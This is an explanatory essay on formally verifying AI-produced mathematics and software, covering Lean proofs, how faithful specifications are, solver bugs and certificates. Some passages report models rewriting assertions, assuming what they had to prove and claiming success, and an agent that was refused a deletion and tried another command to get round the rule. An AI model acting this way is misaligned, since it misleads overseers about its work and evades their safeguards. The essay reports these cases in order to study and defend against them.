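Lean verified that OpenAI's formal theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms, so nobody had to trust the model or follow its reasoning to accept this. But someone still had to read the theorem and confirm that it defined 3-SAT and running time in the usual way. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof the day after the announcement and found that the theorem correctly states the intended result, with the slower running time. Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statements from both companies.

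Anthropic kept its statement file short because reading the statement takes far less work than reading the proof. According to the file's documentation, the match between the statement and the paper is not machine-checked. Anthropic used AI models to compare them.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on what the reader needs from the result. OpenAI's faster running time appears only in the written paper, so anyone who wants to use it has to rely on the written proof. The slower time is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false.

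The companies also measured time on a standard model of an ordinary computer in their papers but on a more theoretical machine in their Lean proofs. Researchers have long known how to convert between such models, but neither company had formalised the conversion. In early November, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, published checks that close most of this gap for both proofs. Claude agents wrote the connecting code, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

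A formal proof can also differ from the written one in its reasoning. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's fluid-flow result. A model writing a proof for Lean can change a step that doesn't work, while the written version may keep the original mistake. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but Lean has then not checked the written argument, which most mathematicians will read and build on.

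They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a specialist can still check one short statement.

Readers also had to work out why the algorithm is fast. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's version on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper as mainly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". According to a *Science* report quoted by Novaknown, OpenAI's first version was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

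Other researchers made faster progress by accepting a somewhat slower algorithm in exchange for a simpler explanation. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a shorter proof, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Impagliazzo and Paturi are examining OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams of MIT and have proposed an online meeting to discuss it.

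The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November greatly widened the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code, made with Claude, and no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community was able to confirm the result the next day partly because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on one written for the proof. Working out the ideas in the code will probably take years.

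## Writing formal specifications and testing whether they say what was meant

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, most software has no ready-made formal statement to prove. Someone has to write the specification, and the proof is worth only as much as what they write. Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example. This Dafny specification requires only that the output is in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
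  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The method returns an empty list whatever the input, and Dafny accepts it. The proof is valid, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. One more line repairs the specification:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each item occurs and ignores the order, so the output must now contain exactly the input's elements. If the line required only the same distinct values, the method could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The new line isn't enough by itself, because a method that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input.

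### How a specification can be unfaithful

| Fault | Sorting example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in order | Wrong code passes |
| Too strong | Each item is larger than the one before | Correct code fails on lists with repeated items |
| Contradictory | The input has more than ten items and fewer than five | Any code passes, because no input qualifies |
| Copy of a bug | The code drops the last item, and the specification says that it should | The faulty code passes |

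Unlike a stricter postcondition, a stricter precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy, because the proof covers fewer inputs. If the specification requires a list without repeats, for example, a method that loses repeated items can pass. A precondition that is too weak can make correct code impossible to verify, as when the method for finding the largest item had to allow for an empty list. A contradictory precondition can go unnoticed until other verified code tries to call the method and cannot satisfy the precondition.

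A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives an example that a language model wrote and the verifier accepted. It specifies a Java method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. It does not constrain the result for any other input. The precondition excludes digits and exclamation marks, even though the method handles them correctly.

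### A procedure for writing and testing one

1. Draft the specification from the request in prose, from the code, or from both.
2. Run the verifier on the code and the specification.
3. Test whether the specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.
4. Compare it with a reference, or with a specification that someone else wrote independently.
5. Have a person who knows what the program is for read it.

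### Drafting from prose or from code

A model writing a specification may have to work from ambiguous prose or buggy code. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. Each function came in three versions. The first described the intended behaviour in prose, the second stated it as a formal *contract* (preconditions and postconditions), and the third also included details the proof would need, such as limits on the size of numbers. Each model had to turn every version into something VeriFast would accept, which produced 2,727 functions.

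Overall, the models kept the code's behaviour in 91.0% of cases, and 92% of the contracts were equivalent to the intended ones or stronger. These averages overstate how well the models write contracts, because in two of the three versions they were given a formal contract and only had to preserve it. When they started from prose, 71% of the contracts were equivalent, 11% were stronger, 13% were weaker and the rest differed in other ways. When they started from a formal contract, almost none became weaker.

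The people who made these judgements often disagreed about the contracts drafted from prose. Fan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the descriptions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence.

Code is more precise, but a specification drafted from code alone can describe only what the code does, so it cannot reveal that the code does the wrong thing. *OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 245 tasks drawn from Hyperkernel, a small verified operating system. Each task gives a model a correct description of one system call (a program's request to the operating system) and C code for it. According to *BODHI* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, the code is correct in 49 of the tasks. Li and colleagues planted between one and five bugs in each of the others.

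| Model | All 245 tasks | Tasks with correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| o1 | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Eight of the twelve models did better when the code was correct. This would fit with models copying bugs but doesn't prove it, and Li and colleagues suggest that buggy code makes the description harder to understand. Many failures were more basic. Depending on the model, between 22% and 86% of the specifications crashed or would not run, and every model failed every task without worked examples in the prompt.

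Reasoning at length didn't help, since o1 did worse than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suspect that long chains of reasoning hurt performance when the prompt is already 20,000 tokens or more. *BODHI* concludes instead that the task depends more on specialist knowledge than on general reasoning. All twelve models are now old, so we can learn little about current ones from the ranking.

### What the verifier's verdict tells us

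A verifier catches broken syntax and any mismatch between the code and the specification that it can detect. A rejection often has nothing to do with the meaning of the specification, though. In the VeriFast study, only 31.4% of the functions passed:

| Model | Prose | Formal contract | Contract with proof details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.1% | 24.1% | 39.3% |
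| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 25.4% | 36.3% |

Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of the failed functions by hand and found 1,652 errors. Of these, 6% were logic errors, 23% were syntax or type errors, and 71% were places where the logic was acceptable but VeriFast needed more help to verify it. Nearly half of the errors could be fixed by changing simple statements, mostly ones that mark where VeriFast should unfold or refold its description of a piece of memory. Even a routine that adds one item to the end of a list needed 34 lines of annotations for 16 lines of code. Functions with loops passed only 11.4% of the time.

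A verifier's acceptance can be just as misleading. Houdini, an older tool without a language model, starts with a large set of conditions built from templates and deletes each one that the verifier disproves. The remaining conditions are true of the code but may describe very little of what it does. Misu and colleagues found that 86.7% of Houdini's specifications for a set of 120 Java methods passed the verifier, but only about 2% also passed a fairly lenient test of whether they were meaningful.

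A language model that has to satisfy a verifier can also take the shortcut of changing the question. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 630 C programs, including 360 from a 2025 verification competition, chosen because they were less likely to be in the models' training data. Each program contains an *assertion*, a condition that must hold at a certain line. The model has to supply the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that a verifier needs to prove the assertion. These specifications are easier to judge than ones written from prose, because the assertion already states the goal.

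In one program, the assertion required every item in an array to be 0, and the model rewrote it to permit a 1 in some cases. To catch such changes, the researchers compared the structure of the code before and after, and checked that every original assertion was still there. Excluding the altered programs lowered the models' success rates by about a fifth on average. Some alterations were harmless, such as defining a constant differently, but a user would still have a proof about a program they hadn't written.

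The table shows results after this check for some of the 15 openly available models, a few of which the researchers counted twice, with and without extended reasoning:

| Model | 270 older programs, one try | 360 new programs, one try | New programs, any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34.7% | 15.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 30.5% | 13.6% | 39.2% |
| GLM-4.6, reasoning | 27.1% | 12.3% | 42.8% |
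| Kimi-K2 | 27.5% | 6.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 27.4% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 6.3% | 0.3% | 5.3% |

The models may have done worse on the new programs because they hadn't seen them before or because those programs are more complex, and the results don't show which. The most common error was a wrong or missing loop invariant, which usually prevents a proof rather than producing a false one. Changing the assertion is more dangerous, but a simple comparison with the original file catches it.

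### Trying right and wrong answers

The cheapest way to find out what a specification means is to try it on examples. For the input 5, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 5. The condition "the output is in order" accepts this, as it should. Now alter the output in three ways:

- 2, 3, 5 (one number changed)
- 1, 3 (one number removed)
- 1, 5, 3 (two numbers swapped)

The condition rejects only the last of these three wrong outputs, so it is too weak. Adding the line about multisets makes the specification reject all three. A specification that rejects a correct output is too strong. Preconditions need to be tested the same way, with inputs they should allow and inputs they should reject.

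Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness, a tool that does this for Java. It removes the method's code, puts in a known input and output, and uses the verifier to check whether the postcondition holds. It then repeats the test with altered outputs, such as a slightly changed number or a list with an item missing. Each method had 100 to 200 extra input-output pairs.

A specification counted as "meaningfully verified" if its postcondition accepted at least half of the correct outputs and rejected at least half of the altered ones. Most verified specifications failed even this low standard. On the set of 120 methods, SpecGen, a system that prompts a model and uses the verifier's feedback, scored 54% for verified specifications but only 24% for meaningfully verified ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 50%. On a harder set of 662 methods, no model scored above 11%.

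The researchers then let an agent, VeriAct, see the results of these tests as it worked. In a typical successful run, the agent fixed the syntax in the first round and, in the second, tightened a postcondition that had accepted altered outputs. Compared with the best prompts, VeriAct with GPT-4o raised the meaningful rate by 5 percentage points on the easier set and 12 on the harder one. The researchers used Spec-Harness both to guide the agent and to score it, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to satisfy that particular test.

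Altered outputs may be too obviously wrong to expose a subtle gap in a specification. If a task has several right answers, an altered output may also be one of them, and a good specification is then wrongly penalized for accepting it.

#### Wrong answers from real programs

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better source of wrong answers, the programming contest website Codeforces. Competitors there can submit inputs, called hacks, that they expect to break each other's solutions. If Codeforces rules an input invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the input is valid and the targeted program gives a wrong output, the postcondition should reject that output. These wrong outputs come from real programs, often ones that had passed the official tests.

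For each of the benchmark's 581 tasks, an agent reads a contest problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and can run the verifier any number of times. A specification counts as correct only if it classifies every test correctly, including hidden ones. A task has about 230 tests on average. Specifications are normally written for a solver and don't run like ordinary code, so the researchers extended Verus to turn them into programs that can check an example.

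| Model | Passed every test | Passed the tests with valid inputs and right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Without the tests that had wrong answers, GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini. The three sample tests that agents saw for each task all had right answers, so they could not reveal that a specification was too weak. The three lowest-scoring models failed largely because their specifications did not compile, which reflects their knowledge of Verus more than their understanding of the tasks.

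Some of the errors resemble the sorting example. One task involves pairs of numbers that share no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers were not both even, which allows 3 and 6. In another task, the goal is to choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest value of the perimeter squared divided by the area. GPT-5.3-Codex required a rectangle but did not require the smallest value. If the sticks can make a 1 by 2 rectangle or a 1 by 8 one, its specification would accept both, although their values are 18 and 40.5.

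Models also left out guarantees about the input. One problem guarantees that all but at most one of a set of rectangles share a common point. The specifications from Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both checked the coordinates of each rectangle but omitted this guarantee. Without it, a prover would lack the fact it needs to verify a correct program, though the omission would not let a wrong program pass.

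A specification can pass every test and still differ from what was meant, because the tests may miss a case that no competitor thought of, much as random sample games missed a rarely used tiebreak.

### Comparing it with the code or another specification

A verifier can sometimes compare a specification with something else, such as code, on every input rather than on examples. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in both directions. Ordinary verification shows that the specification allows whatever the code returns. The paper's *equivalence score* also requires the code to return whatever the specification allows.

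Suppose a method returns the larger of two numbers a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. To pass the check, Dafny must prove that any value meeting the postcondition equals the method's result. For a = 3 and b = 7, the method returns 7, but the postcondition also allows 3 or 100. Dafny therefore can't complete the proof, and the method and postcondition fail the check.

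Zeng and colleagues tried this on 50 examples that experts had written to demonstrate good practice. Fourteen had a flawed specification or faulty code, including five that earlier reviewers had found. One specification omitted the requirement that an array keep its length. The researchers could repair only eight of the fourteen. This is good evidence that people's work needs such checks as much as models' work does.

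A pass means that the code and the specification match, but both can still be wrong. If both leave out the last item of a list, for example, they are equivalent. Zeng and colleagues saw models do something similar, writing a simplified program and a specification to match it. The check also suits only tasks with a single right answer. A faithful specification for the stick problem allows the four lengths in any order, but a program prints them in one order, so the two would not be equivalent. And since Dafny can fail to prove true claims, a failed comparison doesn't show that the specification is bad.

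On a set of newly invented problems, GPT-5 had the best result, producing matching code and specifications for 2.65% of them in up to four tries. Claude Sonnet 4, which had solved 75.8% of an older and simpler set, solved none. The low scores reflect the combined difficulty of writing the code, the specification and two proofs, so models may write good specifications more often than they solve whole problems.

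Comparing a specification with a reference can reveal errors that the specification shares with the code. Li and colleagues had an expert reference specification for every system call. They ran the verifier on many versions of the operating system with planted bugs, once with the model's specification and once with the reference, and counted the model's specification as correct only if both found the same faults every time. This test catches a specification that misses one of the planted bugs or raises a false alarm, but it can't distinguish two specifications that differ only in cases that none of the bugs touch.

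Most new software has no reference to check a specification against, but two people or two models can each write a specification from the same request. A solver can then look for a case where they disagree, as Zhang and colleagues' program did for optimisation problems. For sorting, it might find that a weak specification accepts an empty list as the output for the input [3]. Someone still has to decide which version is right, but one case is much easier to judge than a page of logic. If both writers misread the request in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

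### Having a person read it

Only a person who knows what the program is for can notice a requirement that appears nowhere in the request, the code or the tests. But people also miss errors when they read specifications, as the fourteen flawed expert examples show, and longer specifications are harder to check. Simpler specifications are easier for models to write correctly as well as for people to read. On one Codeforces task, Gemini's complicated postcondition about unions of intervals rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 specified the task correctly by describing it column by column.

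For users who don't read formal logic, Zeng and colleagues propose having a model translate the specification back into prose. In their test, Grok 4 translated the specifications, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 83% of the translations matched the original descriptions. But a translation may hide the gap the user needs to see, for example by describing a specification that only requires the output to be in order as one for sorting a list. Questions about specific inputs and outputs make such a gap easier to notice. A user who learns that this specification accepts an empty list as the sorted version of 5, 1, 3 will spot the fault without reading any logic.

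Asking a model to read the specifications is less reliable. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. Even if it also approved every correct one, about one in eight of its approvals would be mistaken. A different model might judge better because it would be less likely to repeat the same misreading.

### Does specification become the bottleneck?

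Agarwal and colleagues argue that as models get better at writing code and proofs, the hard part becomes specifying what the code should do. An earlier project cited by Li and colleagues supports this. Specifying seL4, an operating system core, took 7 person-months, while verifying it took 11 person-years. If models can do the proof with almost no human work, writing the specification becomes most of the work that remains.

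The Codeforces results support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues looked at tasks where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had a single right output. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 tasks they could check, so it could often solve a problem even when it had failed to state precisely what a solution was. It was also inconsistent across three separate runs, writing a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the tasks but all three times for only 34.8%.

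Other results, some from the same study, are more encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more than three quarters of the tasks right, and at least one model succeeded on at least 86% of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe the task as "within reach for frontier agents". In Faria and colleagues' experiments, models also wrote the specifications, and nearly all of the programs passed. In the VeriFast study, the contract was easier to write than the proof, which caused most of the trouble. The models in all these studies date from early 2026 or before, and later ones are probably better at writing both specifications and proofs.

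The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about the request. A Codeforces problem is carefully edited, with exact limits, official tests and competitors who look for bugs in each other's programs. Under those conditions, a model can draft a specification, and a program can catch most of the mistakes in it. The figures for several models or several tries also depend on the official tests, because without them nobody would know which of three different specifications to keep.

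A company that wants software for calculating refunds has no such tests. It may not have decided how much to refund a customer who returns one item of a discounted pair. A model can write a specification for whichever policy the company chooses, and it could also help by finding cases the request doesn't cover and asking about them. None of these benchmarks measures that ability, because each assumes that the right answer already exists. I expect translating clear requests into specifications to stop being a bottleneck fairly soon, but people will still have to spend time deciding what the software should do.

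## What a solver's or verifier's approval leaves unchecked

A program can meet a faithful specification and still crash. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compressor, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent then ran lean-zip more than 105 million times on automatically altered files. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. They also exposed a crash in lean-zip's archive-opening code, which nobody had verified.

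### What else has to be right

A solver's approval is reliable only if the solver is correct, and solvers sometimes return wrong answers. Philipp gave Z3 a problem that required a set of four numbers from 0 to 3, including 0. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} fits, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande et al., 2025) cites repeated reports of wrong answers from mixed-integer solvers that round their calculations, as commercial ones usually do.

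A proof assistant's kernel is much smaller than a solver, but it can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of these details in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Proofs written in the normal way could not trigger the bug.

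The solver also has to read the problem correctly. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw some of the constraints, so it could prove that a different problem from the one it was given had no solution. Philipp's checker accepted one such proof, which was valid for the problem Sundance had read. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself.

Errors in the data are harder to catch, because the solver and the checker use the same figures. The best day trip, to the museum and on the boat, cost exactly €60. If the museum has since raised its price from €20 to €25, the trip costs €65, but the proof is still valid for the old prices. One precaution is to plan with every price 10% higher. The museum and boat would then cost €66, so the solver would choose the museum and the park, which scores 8 points instead of 11. The crash in lean-zip also came from bad data.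 A 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the file.

Compiled code can also behave differently from the logic that describes it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version returned a different result from its logical definition. This contradiction made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected only proofs that rely on compiled code instead of the kernel for a calculation, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

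Whether verified code runs correctly also depends on the processor. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) lists a fault that made the output of libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, depend on the platform. Cryspen, the library's developer, traced the fault to code that substitutes for a processor-specific instruction. Processors can also miscalculate, as Intel's Pentium did with some divisions in 1994.

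Finally, every proof depends on assumptions about things outside it. Verified code relies on other code to call it properly, and Cryspen acknowledged another fault in an unverified wrapper around verified signature code. Similarly, a travel plan that a solver has approved works only if the airline operates the flight.

### Rounding and tolerances

Most mixed-integer solvers store numbers to about 16 digits and round after each calculation. They accept small violations of the constraints, often up to about one millionth, so that rounding errors don't rule out good plans.

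A badly chosen constant can make a tiny violation large enough to matter. Suppose a warehouse may ship at most 1,000,000 × y items, where y is 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. The solver may accept y = 0.000001 as zero, which lets the closed warehouse ship one item. If the formulation instead uses the warehouse's real capacity, say 500 items, the closed warehouse can ship at most 0.0005 items.

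Solvers also stop once they have shown that a plan is within a set margin of the best. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, give the default margin for commercial solvers as between 0.0001% and 0.01%. At 0.01%, a plan for a €10,000 trip could cost up to €1 more than the cheapest one.

Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of a simplified version of the solver SCIP in exact arithmetic, including each decision to discard a branch of the search. The overwhelming majority were correct. Errors occurred on numerically difficult problems, where they typically affected fewer than ten branches. This is reliable enough for everyday planning, but not for a mathematical proof.

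### Impossible, unknown and timed out

Rounding can also make a solver report that a solvable problem is impossible. *PDLP* (2025) describes a solver for very large linear programmes that did this on two of 49 test problems. A stricter tolerance corrected one of the two errors.

Even when the solver is right, the program around it has to report the result accurately:

| Result | What it establishes | What to tell a traveller |
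|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable, with values | This plan meets the constraints | Here is a plan |
| Unsatisfiable | No plan meets them | These requirements conflict |
| Unknown | Nothing | I couldn't find out whether a plan exists |
| Timed out | Nothing beyond any plan or limit found so far | I ran out of time; here is the best plan so far, if any |

An "unknown" may result more from the solver than from the problem. Z3 can solve a problem and then fail on an equivalent version worded slightly differently. Cebeci et al. (2025) examined 11 such cases and traced six to bugs in Z3. Rewording the problem, trying another solver or allowing more time may therefore produce an answer.

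### What certificates remove from the list, and what they cost

A certificate replaces trust in the solver with trust in the program that reads the problem and checks the certificate. Such programs have bugs too, so Philipp's checkers come with machine-checked proofs that they are correct.

Even a verified checker can print the wrong message. Philipp's agents deliberately introduced errors into one such checker. A version with two commands swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the checker's correctness proof to cover which message it prints.

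The table shows the overhead for several kinds of solver. The figures, from top to bottom, come from *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), Philipp, *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* and *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025).

| Problem | Extra time to write the certificate | Time to check it |
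|---|---|---|
| SAT | not given | Less than solving, with the solver CaDiCaL |
| SMT queries from 20 Verus packages | not given | 22 minutes, compared with 23 for Verus itself |
| MaxSAT | Median 19%, but a tenth of problems took over 4.6 times as long | Too long for practical use |
| MaxSAT with several goals | 14–29% on average | About 10 to 30 times as long as solving |

Mixed-integer solvers that round their calculations can't produce such certificates. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that calculates exactly and can produce one. In benchmark runs with a two-hour limit, exact mode solved 161 cases, compared with 342 in normal mode, and was about ten times slower. The certificate of optimality doesn't cover mistakes the solver makes when it first simplifies the problem.

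*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) splits a mathematical problem into 38 parts and certifies the answer to each, but the certificates don't show that the parts together cover the whole problem. Writing the certificates roughly doubled the solving time and produced 14 gigabytes of files. A single certificate for an undivided run would have exceeded a terabyte.

When an AI agent rewrites a formulation to make it easier to solve, a certificate for the new version doesn't show that the two versions match. *RPX* (2026) describes a separate certificate for the rewrite.

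Certificates also don't cover the translation from code to solver queries. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus he used that let ordinary-looking code prove a false statement. In those cases, Verus sends Z3 the wrong query and Z3 solves it correctly, so the certificate is valid.

For Lean, the equivalent safeguard is checking the finished proof with a second kernel. Someone has to write and maintain that kernel, and users have to keep both up to date. The false Collatz proof got past both Lean's kernel and a second one, nanoda, only because each had its own bug, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The second kernel also has to be designed independently. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the bug in Lean's kernel because lean4lean's developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

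Lean can also check a solver's work. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that rebuilds proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 inside Lean, so users can rely on Lean's kernel instead of cvc5. On most problems, checking took less than ten times as long as with Ethos, a dedicated checker written in C++.

### Placeholders and assumed facts

People rarely write a long proof in order, so proof tools let them leave a gap and carry on, using "sorry" in Lean and Isabelle or "assume" in Dafny and Verus. An author can also add an *axiom*, a statement that the tool accepts without proof. These are useful while the work is in progress, but any left at the end can make the result worthless.

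A gap can sit deep inside a library, far from the final theorem. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's own proof | Every imported library, including any gaps in it |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and added axioms anywhere the theorem depends on them | That the libraries' authors are honest |
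| Re-checking the stored proofs with lean4checker | Finds theorems that skipped the kernel | That nobody has changed the meaning of the statement or corrupted the files |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The kernel, the isolation and the trusted copy |

The second check is a single command that lists the axioms a proof uses. A sound proof normally uses at most three standard axioms. An entry called "sorryAx" means that something is unfinished, and other entries show that the proof uses added axioms or compiled code. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had an extra entry of this kind. The guide treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberate attempts to mislead, so they need the stricter checks. Comparator alone would not have stopped the July bug, because it used only Lean's own kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean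 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Symbolic Software reported that Cryspen's documentation listed one part of libcrux as fully verified, although the standard build accepted its proofs unchecked because checking them was slow. One of these proofs was for the claim that numbers ranging from 0 to 4,095 would all fit in a single bit, which can hold only 0 or 1. Two mistakes in the specification also went unnoticed because proofs were not checked. The code itself was correct in all three cases. This is Symbolic Software's account, and the company was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen at the time.

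Philipp's system automatically audits code against a list of assumptions, each with a reason, and rejects the code if it contains any assumption not on the list. The first version searched the text too narrowly and missed two of four assumptions that an agent had hidden as a test. The repaired version found all four. When a proof assistant can list a theorem's axioms, that list is a better starting point than a text search.

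### Models that learn to satisfy the verifier

A model rewarded whenever a verifier accepts its work will learn whatever gets accepted. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system whose model learned to assume what it was supposed to prove. A filter in another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe. He also cites an industrial report of a coding agent that added an assumption so that failed proof steps would pass, then reported success.

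A model can also come across a bug in the verifier. In May 2025, Lean users discussed a proof from a DeepSeek model that seemed to rely on one (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). One of them, Jason Rute, wrote that the bug got past the editor, the normal build and lean4checker.

None of this requires an intention to deceive, and Philipp writes that he can't separate honest mistakes from gaming in his data. The safeguards are the same in both cases. The developers keep the specification where the model can't edit it, ban new assumptions, and have a separate program rebuild and check everything from scratch. They also disregard the model's report of success. Rules about particular commands are weaker. When one of Philipp's agents was refused while trying to delete leftover files for a legitimate reason, it tried a different command that the rule didn't cover. A second safeguard stopped it.

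### What to publish with an answer

A stranger can check an answer without trusting its author if the author publishes:

1. the original request and the complete formalisation or specification
2. the input data, with its source and date
3. the answer, with its certificate or proof
4. the names, versions and settings of the programs, including tolerances and time limits
5. every axiom, assumption and unverified part, with a reason for each
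6. the commands that repeat the check, and the result they should give

### Guarantees for AI systems that act in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes similar guarantees for AI systems whose actions affect the world. Each system would need a *world model* that describes the effects of its actions, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

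Suppose a robot arm must never be moving when someone is within one metre of it. If people walk at up to 2 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, a person can cover one metre while it brakes. The arm is therefore safe if it starts braking when someone is two metres away. This proof depends on the walking speed and braking time being correct and on the sensor working.

The main objection is that most systems people worry about have no model good enough to base a proof on. Nobody can predict precisely how readers will respond to an AI's emails, or how a new chemical will affect every organ in the body. Nobody has a complete definition of harm. A proof based on a poor model could also give people false confidence.

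Supporters reply that the world model can be incomplete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system, and designers can build it to overestimate what might go wrong. The robot's designers could assume that people run at 10 metres per second, about a sprinter's speed. The arm would then have to start braking when anyone came within six metres, so it might hardly ever move in a busy warehouse. For a system that writes emails, assuming that a reader might do anything would rule out sending any. The reply therefore works well for narrow tasks with physical limits, but much less well for a general assistant. Setting a limit on the probability of harm doesn't avoid the problem, because the limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

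The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large programme on this idea, called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, the agency said it had dropped a planned grant for a team to develop the AI capabilities the programme needed, because frontier models were improving so fast that the programme's leaders expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved its effort to the tools for building models, specifications and proofs.

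Nora Ammann now directs the programme, replacing its founder, David Dalrymple (davidad). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is turning towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in both fields already have exact descriptions of the code or circuit they want to protect, and they can specify many failures without a general definition of harm.

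## Deciding whether a task needs an outside tool

Tools take effort to set up, and some tasks that needed one in 2024 no longer do. The strongest models now rival dedicated planners on standard planning problems and play good chess, but they still fail on most trip-planning problems with many fixed times. A tool is more likely to be worth adding if the model does poorly alone or if someone needs proof that the answer is correct.

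### Planning without a planner

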